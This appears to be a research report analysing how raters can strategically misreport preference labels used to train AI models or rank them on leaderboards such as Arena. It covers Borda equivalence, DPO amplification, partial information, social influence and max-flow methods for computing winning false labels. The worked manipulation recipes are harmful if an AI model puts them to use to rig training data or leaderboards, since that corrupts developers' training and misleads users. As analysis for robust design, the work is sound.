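The left side is the number of comparisons A won, and the right side is A's expected number of wins under the model. Each response has an equation like this, so the fitted model matches every response's total wins, though it may be wrong about particular pairs.

Now suppose raters compare every pair the same number of times, n. Add n/2 to both sides, which is what A could expect to win in n comparisons with itself:

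W_A + n/2 = n [σ(r_A − r_A) + σ(r_A − r_B) + σ(r_A − r_C) + …]

The sum in brackets now includes every response, so B's equation has the same sum with r_B in place of the first r_A in each term. The sum rises with that score, so a response with more wins must have a higher score, and ranking by score is the same as ranking by Borda count. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, a survey by Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026), gives essentially this proof and traces the balancing equation back to Zermelo.

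The proof doesn't depend on why the labels conflict. They may come from people with different tastes, or from one person who judges by helpfulness at one time and by caution at another. Siththaranjan and colleagues call such factors "hidden context" because they affect the labels but aren't an input to the reward model. In a small simulation, they made some options very valuable to half the raters and worthless to the other half. The learned scores followed the Borda count closely and departed from the options' average value.

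Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025) point out in *Distortion of AI Alignment* that the same reasoning applies to leaderboards such as Chatbot Arena, which rank AI models by fitting Bradley–Terry scores to users' comparisons.

### Two false labels

Suppose the developer has narrowed the headache responses down to A, B and C and wants ten labels on each pair. After eight labels per pair, A has 8 wins, B has 11 and C has 5. The painkiller group, which truly ranks A first, B second and C third, supplies the last two labels on each pair. The table shows the results if the group labels every pair honestly and if it labels the pairs that include A honestly but reports C over B both times. Only gaps between scores matter, so C's score is set at 0.

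| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wins after eight labels per pair | 8 | 11 | 5 |
| Final wins, honest labels | 12 | 13 | 5 |
| Fitted scores, honest labels | 1.03 | 1.17 | 0 |
| Final wins, false labels on B and C | 12 | 11 | 7 |
| Fitted scores, false labels on B and C | 0.69 | 0.55 | 0 |

B ranks first with the honest labels, and A ranks first with the false ones. The two sets differ in only two labels, neither of which involves A.

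Voters under the Borda count can have a reason to misreport, so Siththaranjan and colleagues conclude, in general terms, that raters can too when a developer pools their labels in this way.

### When the ranking is not Borda's

The proof requires that raters compare every pair equally often. Siththaranjan and colleagues assume that the developer picks pairs uniformly at random and collects unlimited data, which has the same effect. Halpern and colleagues allow the developer to draw some responses more often than others, as long as the two responses in a pair are drawn independently. The Bradley–Terry ranking then follows a weighted Borda count, in which a win counts for more if the developer draws the beaten response more often.

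The winner can depend on how often each response is drawn for comparison. In an example from Siththaranjan and colleagues, 60% of raters prefer A to B, 60% prefer A to C, and 90% prefer B to C. If the developer draws all three responses equally often, B comes first, although A would beat either of the others in a majority vote. If C makes up less than a quarter of the draws, A comes first. So whoever chooses the responses can change the result without changing any labels. This can also happen by accident, because several near-copies of C would have the same effect as drawing C more often, and Halpern and colleagues note that a language model often produces many near-copies of the same answer.

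The link to Borda can fail entirely if raters never compare some pairs, and with real prompts they never compare most pairs of possible responses. Suppose raters compare A with B ten times and B with C ten times, at the same rates as before, but never compare A with C. A wins 6 of its 10 comparisons and B wins 13 of its 20, so B has both more wins and a higher share of wins. But A gets the higher Bradley–Terry score, because it beat B and B easily beat C. The model's inventors intended it to give credit for beating strong opponents.

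Developers may also process the labels before they fit the scores. According to Halpern and colleagues, many prominent projects replace all the labels on a pair with the majority's choice. The ranking then follows the Copeland rule, which ranks responses by how many head-to-head contests they win. This would have defeated the painkiller group's trick. Suppose that after eight labels per pair, B led A by 5 to 3, A led C by 5 to 3 and B led C by 6 to 2. Two labels for A over B make that contest a tie. Two false labels for C over B leave B ahead of C by 6 to 4 instead of 8 to 2, so B still wins that contest and the ranking doesn't change.

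Borda and Copeland also agree if each pair gets exactly one label, since winning a label is then the same as winning a contest. Consistent with this, *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* (2026) cites Xiao and colleagues (2025) for the result that if a single rater labels each comparison, a response that beats all the others head-to-head comes first under RLHF. Borda doesn't guarantee this in general, as the example with 60% majorities shows.

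The match with Borda also requires that the developer can give each response any score. A real reward model has shared parameters, so it can't adjust one score without affecting others. Halpern and colleagues describe a theorem of Ge and colleagues about reward models that add up weighted features of a response. The best-fitting model of this kind can score one response below another even when every rater prefers the first, which can't happen under a Borda count. The match is therefore exact for a few responses with plenty of labels on each pair, but only a rough guide to a reward model that scores responses no rater has seen.

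### From scores to a trained model

The painkiller group cares about what the finished model recommends, not about the scores themselves. If the developer trains the model only to get a high score, it will always give the top-scoring response, which is the Borda winner, as *Beyond RLHF and NLHF* (2025) observes. With the usual penalty for straying from the reference model, the best possible trained model gives each response with a probability proportional to

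(its probability under the reference model) × e^(r/β),

where β sets the strength of the penalty. A small β makes even narrow gaps in score matter a great deal.

Direct preference optimisation (DPO), a popular method that trains the model on the labels without a separate reward model, leads to the same formula. Its default β is 0.1, which multiplies every gap between fitted scores by ten. If the reference model is equally likely to give A, B or C, honest labels in the example produce a model that recommends B 81% of the time and A 19%. With the two false labels, it recommends A 80% of the time and B 20%. In both cases the model comes close to picking a single winner, even though the fitted scores of A and B differ by only about 0.15.

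A real reference model rarely gives the responses equal probability. If it is 20 times as likely to give B as A before training, B will still be about five times as likely as A after training on the false labels. The false labels still help A, but they don't make it the most likely response. Strictly speaking, the Borda count ranks responses by how much training multiplies their probabilities, not by their final probabilities.

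Holliday, Lesnikowski and Maura-Rivero (2026), in *An Axiomatic Analysis of DPO and NLHF as Reference-Dependent Probabilistic Voting Rules*, show how far the reference model can move DPO from Borda. They used CoVal, an OpenAI dataset in which about 17 people rank four responses to each prompt. For one prompt, adding a rater who ranks a particular response first lowers that response's probability from 87% to 27%, so the rater would have done better not to take part. Under Borda, an extra ballot with a response at the top can only help that response. Among the prompts where one rater could make an appreciable difference, between about 14% and 20% had a case like this, depending on the reference model. When Holliday and colleagues gave all four responses the same starting probability, the effect was negligible.

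They also proved that moving a response up an existing rater's ranking never makes DPO rank it lower. So the painkiller group is still right to report A as better in every comparison that includes it, and only has to think about how to report the other comparisons.

### A system in which honesty pays

Suppose the trained system chooses separately for each user instead of picking one response for everybody. Each user presents it with two of the three responses, and it picks one at random, with probabilities given by the fitted Bradley–Terry scores.

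| Choice | After honest labels | After false labels on B and C |
|---|---|---|
| A over B | 46% | 53% |
| A over C | 74% | 67% |
| B over C | 76% | 63% |

The false labels make the system more likely to pick A over B, but less likely to pick A over C. If the three pairs come up equally often, these changes cancel out exactly. In 30 choices, the system will on average pick A 12 times, B 13 and C 5 after honest labels, and A 12 times, B 11 and C 7 after the false ones. These numbers match each option's total wins in the labels, because the balancing equation forces the fitted model to reproduce those totals. The group would have done better to label honestly, since the false labels gained nothing for A and moved two choices from B to C, which the group likes less than B.

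*Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues, 2026) proves a general theorem of this kind. It describes each response by a list of numbers called features, which might record whether the response names a brand or mentions side effects. Each rater n has a list of weights θ_n, and she values a response at the weighted sum of its features. A query z is a choice between two responses, and α_z is the first response's features minus the second's. The dot product θ_n · α_z then measures how much she prefers the first response to the second. A model with weights θ picks the first with probability σ(θ · α_z).

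Wojtowicz and colleagues sum up what a model does in a single list of numbers, which they call its impact:

ψ(θ) = the average over queries of (σ(θ · α_z) − ½) α_z

A rater's benefit from the model, compared with tossing a coin for every query, is θ_n · ψ(θ), so two models with the same impact are equally good for her, even if they answer some queries differently.

The proof that honesty pays has two steps. The first is to apply the balancing equation to weights instead of separate scores. Let μ_z be the share of labels on query z that favour the first response. At the best-fitting weights, the average of (μ_z − σ(θ · α_z)) α_z over the training queries is zero. If users later send the same mix of queries, the model's impact is therefore

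the average over queries of (μ_z − ½) α_z.

The model is therefore exactly as good for every rater as a system that answers each query by drawing one of that query's labels at random, but the two can give different answers. In the example with honest labels, the raters split 5–5 between A and B, while the fitted model picks A only 46% of the time.

The second step looks at one rater's benefit, which is now the average over queries of

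(μ_z − ½) × (how much she prefers the first response).

Her label on a query can change only that query's μ_z. She wants μ_z to be as high as possible if she prefers the first response and as low as possible if she prefers the second. Honest labels therefore make every term as large as it can be, whatever the other raters report. The same is true for a coalition whose members share the same preferences.

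This is consistent with the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem, which concerns rules that pick one winner from three or more options. Here, each query is a separate vote between two options, and a label on one query doesn't affect the result of another. Wojtowicz and colleagues call this "voting by issues" and prove that it is strategyproof whenever an extra vote for a response never makes it less likely to win. If every rater has a fixed share of the labels on every query, the rule amounts to picking a rater at random and following their preferences, which is known as a random dictatorship.

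### Which conditions fail

The theorem and the painkiller group's success involve the same labels and fitted scores, but differ in how the system uses the scores. In the theorem, a small lead in score makes a response slightly more likely to win each choice. When the system gives everyone the top response, a small lead determines which response everyone gets, so the group is willing to give up some of B's wins over C to get that lead. DPO with its default setting is much closer to the second case. If it chose between A and B alone, the false labels would raise A's chance from 19% to 80%, with almost no loss against C. The theorem does not cover a chatbot that always or nearly always produces the highest-scoring response.

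The match between training and deployment is also fragile. Suppose raters compare all three pairs, but later users only ask the system to choose between A and B. The false labels then raise A's chance of being chosen from 46% to 53%, and the loss against C has no effect. Wojtowicz and colleagues accept that developers may not know what mix of queries to expect. Training and deployment differ even more for a chatbot, because people type new prompts and the model writes its own responses instead of choosing between two that raters have seen.

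Their other main condition is that labels are free of noise, so that a rater who prefers A even slightly always picks A. Real raters are less consistent. Under the Bradley–Terry model, a rater with a mild preference for A might pick it 60% of the time, and one with a strong preference 95%. The labels then reflect how strong preferences are, and raters can exaggerate. The rater with the mild preference would get more of what she wants by picking A every time. Wojtowicz and colleagues prove that exaggerating always benefits the rater in this case, and that a bigger exaggeration is always slightly better, so there is no best lie. Their result is compatible with a 2025 proof by Kleine Buening and colleagues that existing RLHF methods are not strategyproof.

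This kind of lie does less harm than the painkiller group's, because the rater overstates her certainty but still reports her true preference. The same temptation to exaggerate would be more obvious in a system that asked raters whether a response was "slightly better" or "much better" and gave more weight to "much better".

Wojtowicz and colleagues also work out how far noise can move the model's impact away from that of the strategyproof rule. The distance is at most

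L × the average over raters of e^(−ηm_n),

where L is the average length of α_z, η measures how consistent raters are, and m_n is the strength of rater n's preference on the query she finds hardest. (The average gives each rater the same weight as the labels do.) No model's impact can be longer than L/2. If every rater picks her preferred response 95% of the time even on her hardest query, the bound is about 0.05L, a tenth of that maximum. If she does so only 55% of the time, the bound is about 0.82L, which rules out very little. With thousands of queries, nearly everyone will find at least one a toss-up.

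The bound probably overstates the problem because it treats every query as if it were as hard as the hardest one. An intermediate step in the proof gives a tighter limit, which depends on how often a rater picks the response she likes less, averaged over all queries. A rater who rarely makes this error has little to gain by exaggerating, even if some queries leave her undecided. Her gain is also smaller if she contributes a smaller share of the labels, and that share would be half a percent if 200 raters contributed equally.

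The theorem also relies on fixed features. If training changes how the model represents responses, or if the features leave out something raters care about, the guarantee is only approximate.

The headache example depends most on how the system uses the scores. The group's labels contain no noise, and raters compare every pair equally often, so the lie works only because the system then favours the top response so heavily.

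### What is left for hardness to do

Where the conditions of the theorem hold, the painkiller group's best strategy is to report what its members think, so more computing power would not help it. Computational hardness could matter only in a system where raters can gain by lying, such as one that trains the model towards the top-scoring response.

In the example, though, a group that can see the current totals of 8 wins for A, 11 for B and 5 for C can find the lie with almost no computation. It has six labels to give. Four involve A, and the group should favour A in all of them, bringing A to 12 wins, because that can only help. The other two compare B and C, so the group only has to decide whether to report C over B never, once or twice. B would finish with 13, 12 or 11 wins, and C with at most 7.

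## Which feedback systems show raters earlier votes, and does that help a manipulator?

The painkiller group worked out its false labels from the running totals, but not every feedback system shows raters such totals. A manipulator's chances also depend on whether labels arrive one after another, whether the rule that combines them is public, and whether one person can vote many times.

| System | In sequence? | Do raters see an aggregate? | Is the rule public? | Can one person vote repeatedly? |
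|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contract raters | Yes | Unknown for most projects | Sometimes | Yes, on many comparisons |
| Repeated rounds with an updated model | Yes, in batches | No totals as far as is known, but they see a model trained on earlier labels | Sometimes | Yes |
| Public model arena | Yes | Yes, a leaderboard | Yes | Yes, on many comparisons |
| Collective Constitutional AI | Yes | Unclear | Yes, published afterwards | Once on each statement |
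| Forum votes reused as labels | Yes | Usually, a score beside each post | Not when people vote | Once per account on each post |

A contract rater works through a queue of comparisons and may supply thousands of labels. Although the labels arrive in sequence, raters can't necessarily see each other's. That depends on the developer's private software, so outsiders usually can't tell.

Some developers collect labels in rounds. In 2022, for example, Anthropic described training an assistant by collecting fresh feedback on models that it updated about once a week. Raters in such a system can learn something about earlier labels by questioning the current model, even if they never see vote totals. Suppose the honest labels in the headache example have produced a model that recommends B 81% of the time and A 19%. A rater who asked it the headache question 100 times would usually get B between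 73 and 89 times. She would know that B was ahead of A, but not by how many labels.

Seeing the updated model can also change the labels honest raters give. In a human study, Dandekar, Deshmukh and colleagues (2025) found that raters' beliefs about a system's abilities significantly affect their preferences (*A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF*). They give the example of a car that can take a short route along a cliff edge or a longer, safer one. A rater who thinks the car drives perfectly may prefer the short route, but one who has seen it swerve may not.

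### Arenas, public consultations and forums

The closest match to the headache example is a public arena, where anyone can compare AI models. Arena's *How It Works* explains that a user types a prompt, reads answers from two anonymous models and votes for the better one. The site then reveals the models' names. The votes determine public leaderboards, and Arena shares some of the feedback with model developers. The ranking rule is also public, since Arena's *FAQ* says the site uses Bradley–Terry scores.

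A user can vote in many of these battles, within limits. *Exploring and Mitigating Adversarial Manipulation of Voting-Based Leaderboards*, by Huang, Nasr and colleagues, lists rate limits, bot protection and detection of malicious users among the site's defences, and says that a login would be added soon. TTS Arena, which compares speech models, requires an account at least 30 days old. Its public ratings update after a vote if the text came unchanged from the site's own pool of prompts. Arena's leaderboard may lag further behind the votes, because under an old policy, from when the site was called LMArena, it was to be published "periodically".

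An arena voter can see from the leaderboard which rival to hurt, but unlike the painkiller group, she doesn't know which models wrote the two answers in front of her unless she can recognise them. The site also chooses the pair. However, a new model's rating depends on relatively few votes. Under its policy of April 2026, Arena keeps testing an anonymous model until its rating is stable, which takes at least 1,000 votes. Twenty coordinated votes would be 2% of that minimum.

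In 2023, Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project ran a public consultation called Collective Constitutional AI. About 1,000 Americans used a platform called Polis to vote on principles for a chatbot, and they could add their own. Polis can show participants how opinion is dividing as votes come in, but organisers can switch that display off, and it is unclear whether these participants saw it.

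Forum users usually see earlier votes. The Stanford Human Preferences dataset turns Reddit votes into preference labels by pairing two comments on the same post and treating the later one as better if it has the higher score. Those voters could normally see a comment's score, but they had no reason to think they were training a reward model.

### What the totals are worth

Suppose forty raters have voted by plurality, giving A 10 votes, B 14 and C 16. A coalition of five other raters prefers A to B and B to C.

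| The coalition's five votes | A | B | C | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All for A | 15 | 14 | 16 | C |
| All for B | 10 | 19 | 16 | B |

If the coalition votes last, it can see that A cannot win, so it votes for B and C loses. If it had voted for A before seeing the totals, C would have won by 16 to 15. Seeing the totals therefore gets the coalition its second choice instead of its last, and it needs only addition to work out how to vote.

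This is consistent with the earlier result that under plurality a coalition gains nothing by watching later votes come in, because that result is only about what the coalition can guarantee. In practice, outsiders usually divide their votes, and seeing how they divide them helps the coalition. But the coalition has to vote late to benefit, and its members can't count on doing so if they don't know the voting order.

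Knowing only who is ahead would be much less useful. If the outsiders had given A 14 votes and B 10, C would still lead with 16, but the coalition should vote for A, because a false vote for B would let C win.

### A voter who takes no risks

Conitzer, Walsh and Xia (2011), in *Dominating Manipulations in Voting with Partial Information*, study a single cautious voter. She lies only if her false ballot could give her a better result than her honest one and could never give her a worse one, whatever the votes she can't see. They call a lie like this a dominating manipulation. Whether she can have one depends on what she knows:

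| What she knows about the other votes | Can she have a dominating manipulation? |
|---|---|
| Nothing | Not under Borda, nor under any rule that always elects an option that beats every other head-to-head |
| The current winner | Not under most rules |
| The current scores | Yes, under most scoring rules |
| Almost everything about each ballot | Yes, but finding one is NP-hard under Borda, Copeland and maximin, and easy under plurality and veto |
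| Every ballot | Yes, and finding one is easy under most rules, but NP-hard under instant runoff and ranked pairs |

With no information, honesty is also safe under every other scoring rule if there are enough voters. For four options, twelve others are enough.

A single voter who knows every ballot can manipulate Borda with the greedy method, so it is surprising that the problem becomes NP-hard when as few as four pairwise preferences are missing from each ballot. The proof starts from a puzzle in which you must choose from a collection of three-item groups so that each item appears exactly once. Conitzer, Walsh and Xia turn each item into an option in an election and add three more: the manipulator's favourite A, a rival B, and D, which can't win. Her honest ballot begins A, B, D. The lie is to swap B and D, which lowers B's score by one point.

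Each group becomes a voter who ranks the group's three options just above D. The manipulator doesn't know whether this voter puts A above all four of these options, below them all or somewhere in between. Moving A from above all four to below them takes 4 points from A and gives 1 more to each of the group's options. Suppose there are six items, and the known parts of the ballots are such that, if all these voters put A above their four options, A leads B by 8 points and B leads each item's option by 1.

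B can catch A only if two voters put A below all four options. Those voters' groups can't overlap, because an option that gained 2 points would overtake B. So B can win only if two of the groups together contain each of the six items exactly once. In that case B wins on a tie-break, and the lie would make A win instead. If no such pair exists, the lie never changes the result. The manipulator therefore has to solve the puzzle to know whether the lie can help.

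Conitzer, Walsh and Xia conclude that limiting a manipulator's information is a promising way to prevent strategic voting. But their hardness result is again about the worst case. With only four responses, a computer could test each of a rater's 23 possible false ballots against every set of Borda totals consistent with what she knows. She may also be willing to take a risk. For example, a voter who knows only that C is ahead but thinks B is probably second might reasonably vote for B.

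The difficulty also depends on what the manipulator wants to know. *Complexity of Manipulation with Partial Information in Voting* (2016) considers Strong Manipulation, in which the manipulators want ballots that make their candidate win whatever the missing preferences are. This problem is easy in most of the cases the paper covers, although finding a dominating manipulation is NP-hard under most of the same voting rules.

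The totals that help a manipulator depend on the voting rule. Under Borda, the last voter needs only the current scores. Under instant runoff, she needs to know both the number of first-place votes for each option and where those votes will go if that option drops out.

### Neural networks that learn to lie

A manipulator with partial information could also learn from practice. In *Learning to Manipulate Under Limited Information*, Holliday, Kristoffersen and Pacuit (2025) trained more than 100,000 small neural networks to vote strategically in simulated elections with 5 to 21 voters and 3 to 6 candidates. Each network took as input one voter's valuation of every candidate and one piece of information about the electorate, and output a ranking for that voter to submit, while everyone else voted honestly.

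They tested eight rules. Plurality, Borda, instant runoff, Nanson and Stable Voting appeared earlier, and Minimax is another name for maximin. Black's rule elects the candidate who beats every other head-to-head, or the Borda winner if there is no such candidate. Split Cycle discards the narrowest victory in every cycle of head-to-head results (such as A beating B, B beating C and C beating A), then elects whoever is undefeated.

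The networks had one of six kinds of information:

- each candidate's number of first-place votes;
- the order of the candidates by first-place votes;
- the winner of each head-to-head contest;
- the margin of each head-to-head contest;
- the order of those margins by size;
- the candidate or candidates who would win if everyone voted honestly.

Holliday, Kristoffersen and Pacuit measured a network's gain as

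(value of the result after its ballot − value of the honest result) / (value of its best candidate − value of its worst).

A gain of 0.1 is a tenth of the way from the worst candidate to the best. Each network's average gain was compared with that of an ideal manipulator who saw every ballot and always chose the best reply.

Borda was highly manipulable even with limited information. In two of the three models of voters' preferences, large enough networks could gain by voting strategically under all eight rules when they knew only who won each head-to-head contest, though the size of the gain varied greatly. Knowing the margins as well helped little except under Borda and Black's rule. Knowing the first-place votes was much less useful, and with six candidates it clearly helped only under plurality.

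Instant runoff resisted the networks well, although an ideal manipulator could exploit it more than some of the other rules. Networks that knew only who would win under honest voting still made 30% to 40% of the ideal manipulator's gain under instant runoff. With the same information, they lost or gained almost nothing under Minimax and Split Cycle. In the third model, which placed voters and candidates on a two-dimensional map, even the best networks couldn't gain by manipulating Minimax, Split Cycle or Nanson. In the other two models, they did learn to manipulate Nanson, which is NP-hard to manipulate in the worst case.

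The painkiller group's screen shows Borda totals, which weren't among the six kinds of information. But anyone who knows all the head-to-head margins and the number of voters can calculate them, so the networks given margins had at least as much information as the screen provides. They also had an easier task than the sixty-first rater, because their information covered the whole electorate, while she knows only the first sixty raters' reports and has to guess the rest.

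### If everyone knows what everyone wants

A manipulator would have less to guess if she knew what the later raters wanted. *Stackelberg Voting Games* (Xia and Conitzer, 2010) and *Equilibria of Plurality Voting with Abstentions* (Desmedt and Elkind, 2010) analyse sequential elections in which all voters are strategic, see the earlier votes and know one another's preferences. To compute the outcome, one works backwards, first finding the last voter's best vote for every possible set of earlier votes. The second-last voter can predict that reply, so one finds her best vote next, and continues back to the first voter.

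*Paradoxes in Sequential Voting* (Babichenko, Dean and Tennenholtz, 2018) repeats an example from Xia and Conitzer in which two voters use plurality voting. The first voter ranks the options A, C, B, and the second ranks them B, A, C. C wins any tie it is in, and B wins a tie with A.

| First voter's vote | Second voter's best reply | Winner |
|---|---|---|
| A | B | B, on the tie-break |
| B | B | B |
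| C | Makes no difference | C |

The first voter prefers C to B, so she votes for C and it wins, although both voters would rather have A.

Visible votes can also give an early voter a way to manipulate later ones. Babichenko and colleagues give an example with five voters, again under plurality:

| Voter | True ranking | Vote |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | C, A, B | B |
| 2 | A, C, B | C |
| 3 | A, C, B | C |
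| 4 | B, A, C | B |
| 5 | C, B, A | C |

A would beat either rival in a head-to-head vote, but C wins because voter 1 votes for B, her least favourite. If voters 2 and 3 then voted for A, voters 4 and 5 would both vote for B, and B would win with three votes. Voters 2 and 3 like B least, so they settle for C. If voter 1 had honestly voted for C, voters 2 and 3 could have voted for A, voter 4 would have joined them to stop C, and A would have won.

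In other examples from Babichenko and colleagues, the winner is an option that would lose to every other option head-to-head. But in Xia and Conitzer's simulations of plurality and veto, more voters on average preferred the strategic outcome to the outcome of honest voting.

Desmedt and Elkind prove that with only two options, the majority's choice always wins and nobody votes against their true preference. But if voting takes a little effort and people can abstain, the final totals may be a poor measure of each option's support. Suppose five voters prefer A, B, A, B and A, in that order. The first votes for A and the other four abstain, because each can see that voting wouldn't change the result. The total is 1–0 for A, although two of the five prefer B.

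Desmedt and Elkind showed that computing the outcome with more options is in PSPACE, and suspected that it was hard. They also found that it is easy when the number of options is fixed, because voters only need to consider the vote totals. The bigger obstacle for the painkiller group is knowing what 120 strangers want. Babichenko and colleagues accept that assuming voters know each other's preferences is unrealistic in large elections and more plausible in small committees. An arena comes closer to meeting this assumption than most feedback systems, because some past votes are public. In *Leaderboard Hacking*, Fleisig, Baumann and colleagues (2026) used more than 100,000 of these votes from LMArena, and a manipulator could use the same data to estimate how later users will vote.

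### A first vote that changes honest ones

An early vote can influence later ones even if nobody votes strategically. Muchnik, Aral and Taylor tested this in *Social Influence Bias* (2013) on a news site where users could vote comments up or down. Over five months, they randomly gave some new comments an up-vote and others a down-vote, and left the rest alone. The experiment covered 101,281 comments, according to MIT News. Because the assignment was random, later differences in ratings could not be due to quality.

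An artificial up-vote made the next viewer 32% more likely to vote the comment up, which would raise a 5% chance to 6.6%. The effect accumulated, and these comments finished with ratings 25% higher on average. An artificial down-vote attracted some further down-votes, but other users responded by voting the comment up, so it had no lasting effect.

The same groups of users gave a larger share of up-votes after seeing an artificial one, which suggests that some people's opinions had changed. More people voted on comments that had received either kind of artificial vote, but Taylor (2013), in *Science paper on Social Influence Bias*, reports little evidence that the higher ratings came from a different mix of voters. The effect appeared in politics, business, and culture and society, but not in economics, IT, "fun" or general news.

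A coalition could exploit this by voting early. It would give up the information it could gain by waiting, but each of its votes might attract honest votes, and it wouldn't have to predict how anyone else would vote. It would do better to promote its own favourite than to attack a rival, since other users tended to correct the down-votes.

It is unclear how well this would work on preference labels, because rating a single comment is different from comparing two responses. Forum votes reused as labels are the most exposed, because people see a comment's score when they vote on it. The Stanford dataset's rule of preferring the later comment corrects for the extra time older comments have had to collect votes, but not for an early vote that made a comment look popular. Arena voters are less exposed, because they don't know which models they are comparing. The painkiller group's fellow raters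 would see A's running total each time they compared it with a rival, so a few early labels for A might persuade some of them to prefer it too.

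## Do the hardness results carry over to preference labels?

Nobody appears to have published a theorem on how hard it is to manipulate preference labels. The closest work, *How Hard Is It to Rig a Benchmark?* (2026), applies the theory of manipulation and bribery to leaderboards that rank AI models by benchmark results. Without such a theorem, we can only judge whether the hardness results carry over by comparing the voting theorems' assumptions with how developers collect and use labels, and most of those assumptions don't hold.

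### Labels don't have to form a ranking

Davies and colleagues' proof that Borda is computationally hard for two voters to manipulate relies on each ballot being a full ranking. A ballot that ranks A first among seven responses gives the other six 5, 4, 3, 2, 1 and 0 points in some order, and the hard part is fitting two such orders together. A rater who labels pairs one at a time isn't bound by this constraint, because she can report B over C, C over D and D over B, which no ranking allows.

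Honest people sometimes have preferences like this. Faliszewski, Hemaspaandra and colleagues (2008), in *Llull and Copeland Voting Computationally Resist Bribery and Control*, give the example of Bob, who is often in a hurry. He prefers a diner to fast food and a fancy restaurant to a diner, because each is worth a slightly longer wait. But he prefers fast food to the fancy restaurant, because the combined extra wait is too long. Ramon Llull's thirteenth-century voting system let voters express such preferences.

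Suppose the last two raters belong to the painkiller group, and each will label every pair of the seven responses once. Both favour A whenever it appears. B, C and D can then each gain 3 more wins without overtaking A, and E, F and G can each gain 7. These limits add up to 30, which is also the number of labels the two raters will give on pairs without A, so every rival has to reach its limit exactly.

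Two rankings can't achieve this. The rival that gets 0 points from the first ballot can't reach 7, so it must have a limit of 3 and needs 3 points from the second ballot. The rival that gets 4 points from the first ballot must have a limit of 7, so it also needs 3 points from the second. But the second ballot gives 3 points to only one rival.

Separate labels can do this. The two raters disagree on every pair within B, C and D, and on every pair within E, F and G, which gives each response 2 wins. They also give 18 labels to the pairs that take one response from each trio. B beats E once, C beats F once, D beats G once, and E, F and G win the other 15. B, C and D finish with 3 wins each, and E, F and G with 7 each. To produce these labels, at least one rater has to report a cycle.

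### A problem from baseball

A computer can find such labels quickly, however many responses there are. If only the coalition's labels are still to come, and the response with the most wins comes first, the problem is the same as working out whether a sports team can still finish top of its league. Each response is a team, and each remaining label is a game whose result the coalition can choose. *New property and a faster algorithm for baseball elimination* (1999) credits Schwartz with showing in the 1960s that this is a maximum-flow problem, which means finding the most that can be sent from a source to a sink through a network of pipes, each with a limited capacity.

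First give A all the remaining labels that involve it, because they can only help. Then build this network:

| Pipe | Capacity | In the example |
|---|---|---|
| From the source to each pair of rivals | The number of labels the coalition has left on that pair | 2 for each of 15 pairs |
| From each pair to each of its two responses | Unlimited | Unlimited |
| From each rival to the sink | A's final wins minus the rival's wins so far | 3 for B, C and D; 7 for E, F and G |

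Each unit of flow is one label, which goes from the source to the pair being compared, then to the winning response, then to the sink. The capacities of the pipes into the sink stop any rival from overtaking A. If a rival is already ahead of A's final total, the coalition has failed. Otherwise, A can finish first or tie for first exactly when the network can carry all the remaining labels, which is 30 units in the example. Because the capacities are whole numbers, there is a maximum flow in whole units, and it gives the coalition a label for each remaining comparison. Standard programs solve such problems quickly, and even with 100 responses the network has 4,851 pairs.

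If A can't finish first, the same calculation shows why. MIT OpenCourseWare's *Baseball Elimination* (2015) uses the American League East table of 30 August 1996, but with an invented record for Detroit. Suppose Detroit has 48 wins and 28 games left, so it can reach 76. It can't finish first, even though no other team has more than 75 wins. New York, Baltimore and Boston have 215 wins between them and 14 games left against one another, so they will finish with at least 229 and at least one of them must reach 77. Similarly, A can't finish first if some group of rivals has more labels to share among themselves than they can take without one of them passing A.

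Aziz, Brill and colleagues (2015), in *Possible and Necessary Winners of Partial Tournaments*, proved in general that it is easy to decide from pairwise totals whether an option can still win under Borda. They note that the same question is hard for partly completed rankings. Their theorem isn't about AI training, but it applies directly to labels if the developer counts wins. It also applies to Bradley–Terry scores when raters compare every pair equally often and each response can have any score, because both methods then rank the responses identically.

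The flow method extends to a group that has to label before outsiders do. In the worst case for the group, the outsiders favour one rival in every comparison that includes it and never favour A. The capacity of each rival's pipe to the sink therefore has to shrink by the number of labels outsiders have yet to give in comparisons that include that rival, and A's final total can't include any outsiders' labels. Rivals can be checked separately because the outsiders need only one of them to beat A. The method also covers a group that will accept only A and doesn't know the voting order, because going first is the worst order for it.

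If the group knows the order and can react to outsiders along the way, it can use this method to confirm that a win is safe, but not to rule one out. How hard that problem is with many responses is unclear. Short labels alone don't make it easy, because an artificial rule like the one Hemaspaandra and colleagues devised could treat each label as the truth value of one variable, and the problem would still be PSPACE-hard. Such a rule relies on a record of which voter decided which variable, which a count of wins doesn't keep.

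Changing existing labels is easy too. Döring and Peters (2024), in *Margin of Victory for Weighted Tournament Solutions*, use a flow problem to find the fewest pairwise results to reverse so that a losing option wins under Borda. In one of their examples, with four options and ten comparisons on each pair, reversing three of the sixty results is enough. Someone who alters labels in transit to the developer would face this problem.

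A similar contrast appears under Llull's rule, a version of Copeland in which both options get a point for a tie. Faliszewski and colleagues prove that working out which voters to bribe is NP-hard if the briber replaces whole ballots, but that the bribery problem is easy if the briber pays to change individual pairwise preferences and voters' preferences can form cycles.

A developer could bring back the ranking constraint by asking raters to rank all the responses to a prompt, but this makes little difference with four responses. If all twenty members of the painkiller group vote last and put A first, each has only six ways to order the rivals. Only the number of members who use each order matters, so the group has 53,130 possible plans, and a computer can check them all.

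### Raters' weights are too small

A developer might also give some raters' labels more weight. Conitzer and colleagues suggest possible reasons, such as that some raters are more experienced or more highly rated, or that some aren't fully independent because others have influenced them.

Weights can make even separate labels hard to manipulate. Suppose the only labels left compare B with C, and each can gain at most 12 points without overtaking A. The remaining raters are all coalition members, with weights 8, 7, 5 and 4. To keep A ahead, the coalition must split its weight exactly in half, which is the Partition problem again. The flow method no longer works because a rater can't give part of a label to B and the rest to C.

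As before, this is hard only if the weights are very large. Otherwise a program can list every total that B could receive. It starts with 0, then takes each rater in turn and adds her weight to every total already on the list, keeping the old totals as well:

| After the rater with weight | Possible totals for B |
|---|---|
| 8 | 0, 8 |
| 7 | 0, 7, 8, 15 |
| 5 | 0, 5, 7, 8, 12, 13, 15, 20 |

The total 12 appears after three raters, so an even split exists. With 1,000 raters and whole-number weights up to 100, no total can exceed 100,000, so the list never has more than 100,001 entries. The program needs at most about 100 million additions, which an ordinary computer can do within a few seconds. If the group has only twenty members, no total can exceed 2,000, and dividing their weight among three rivals takes a table of about four million entries, since the first two totals determine the third.

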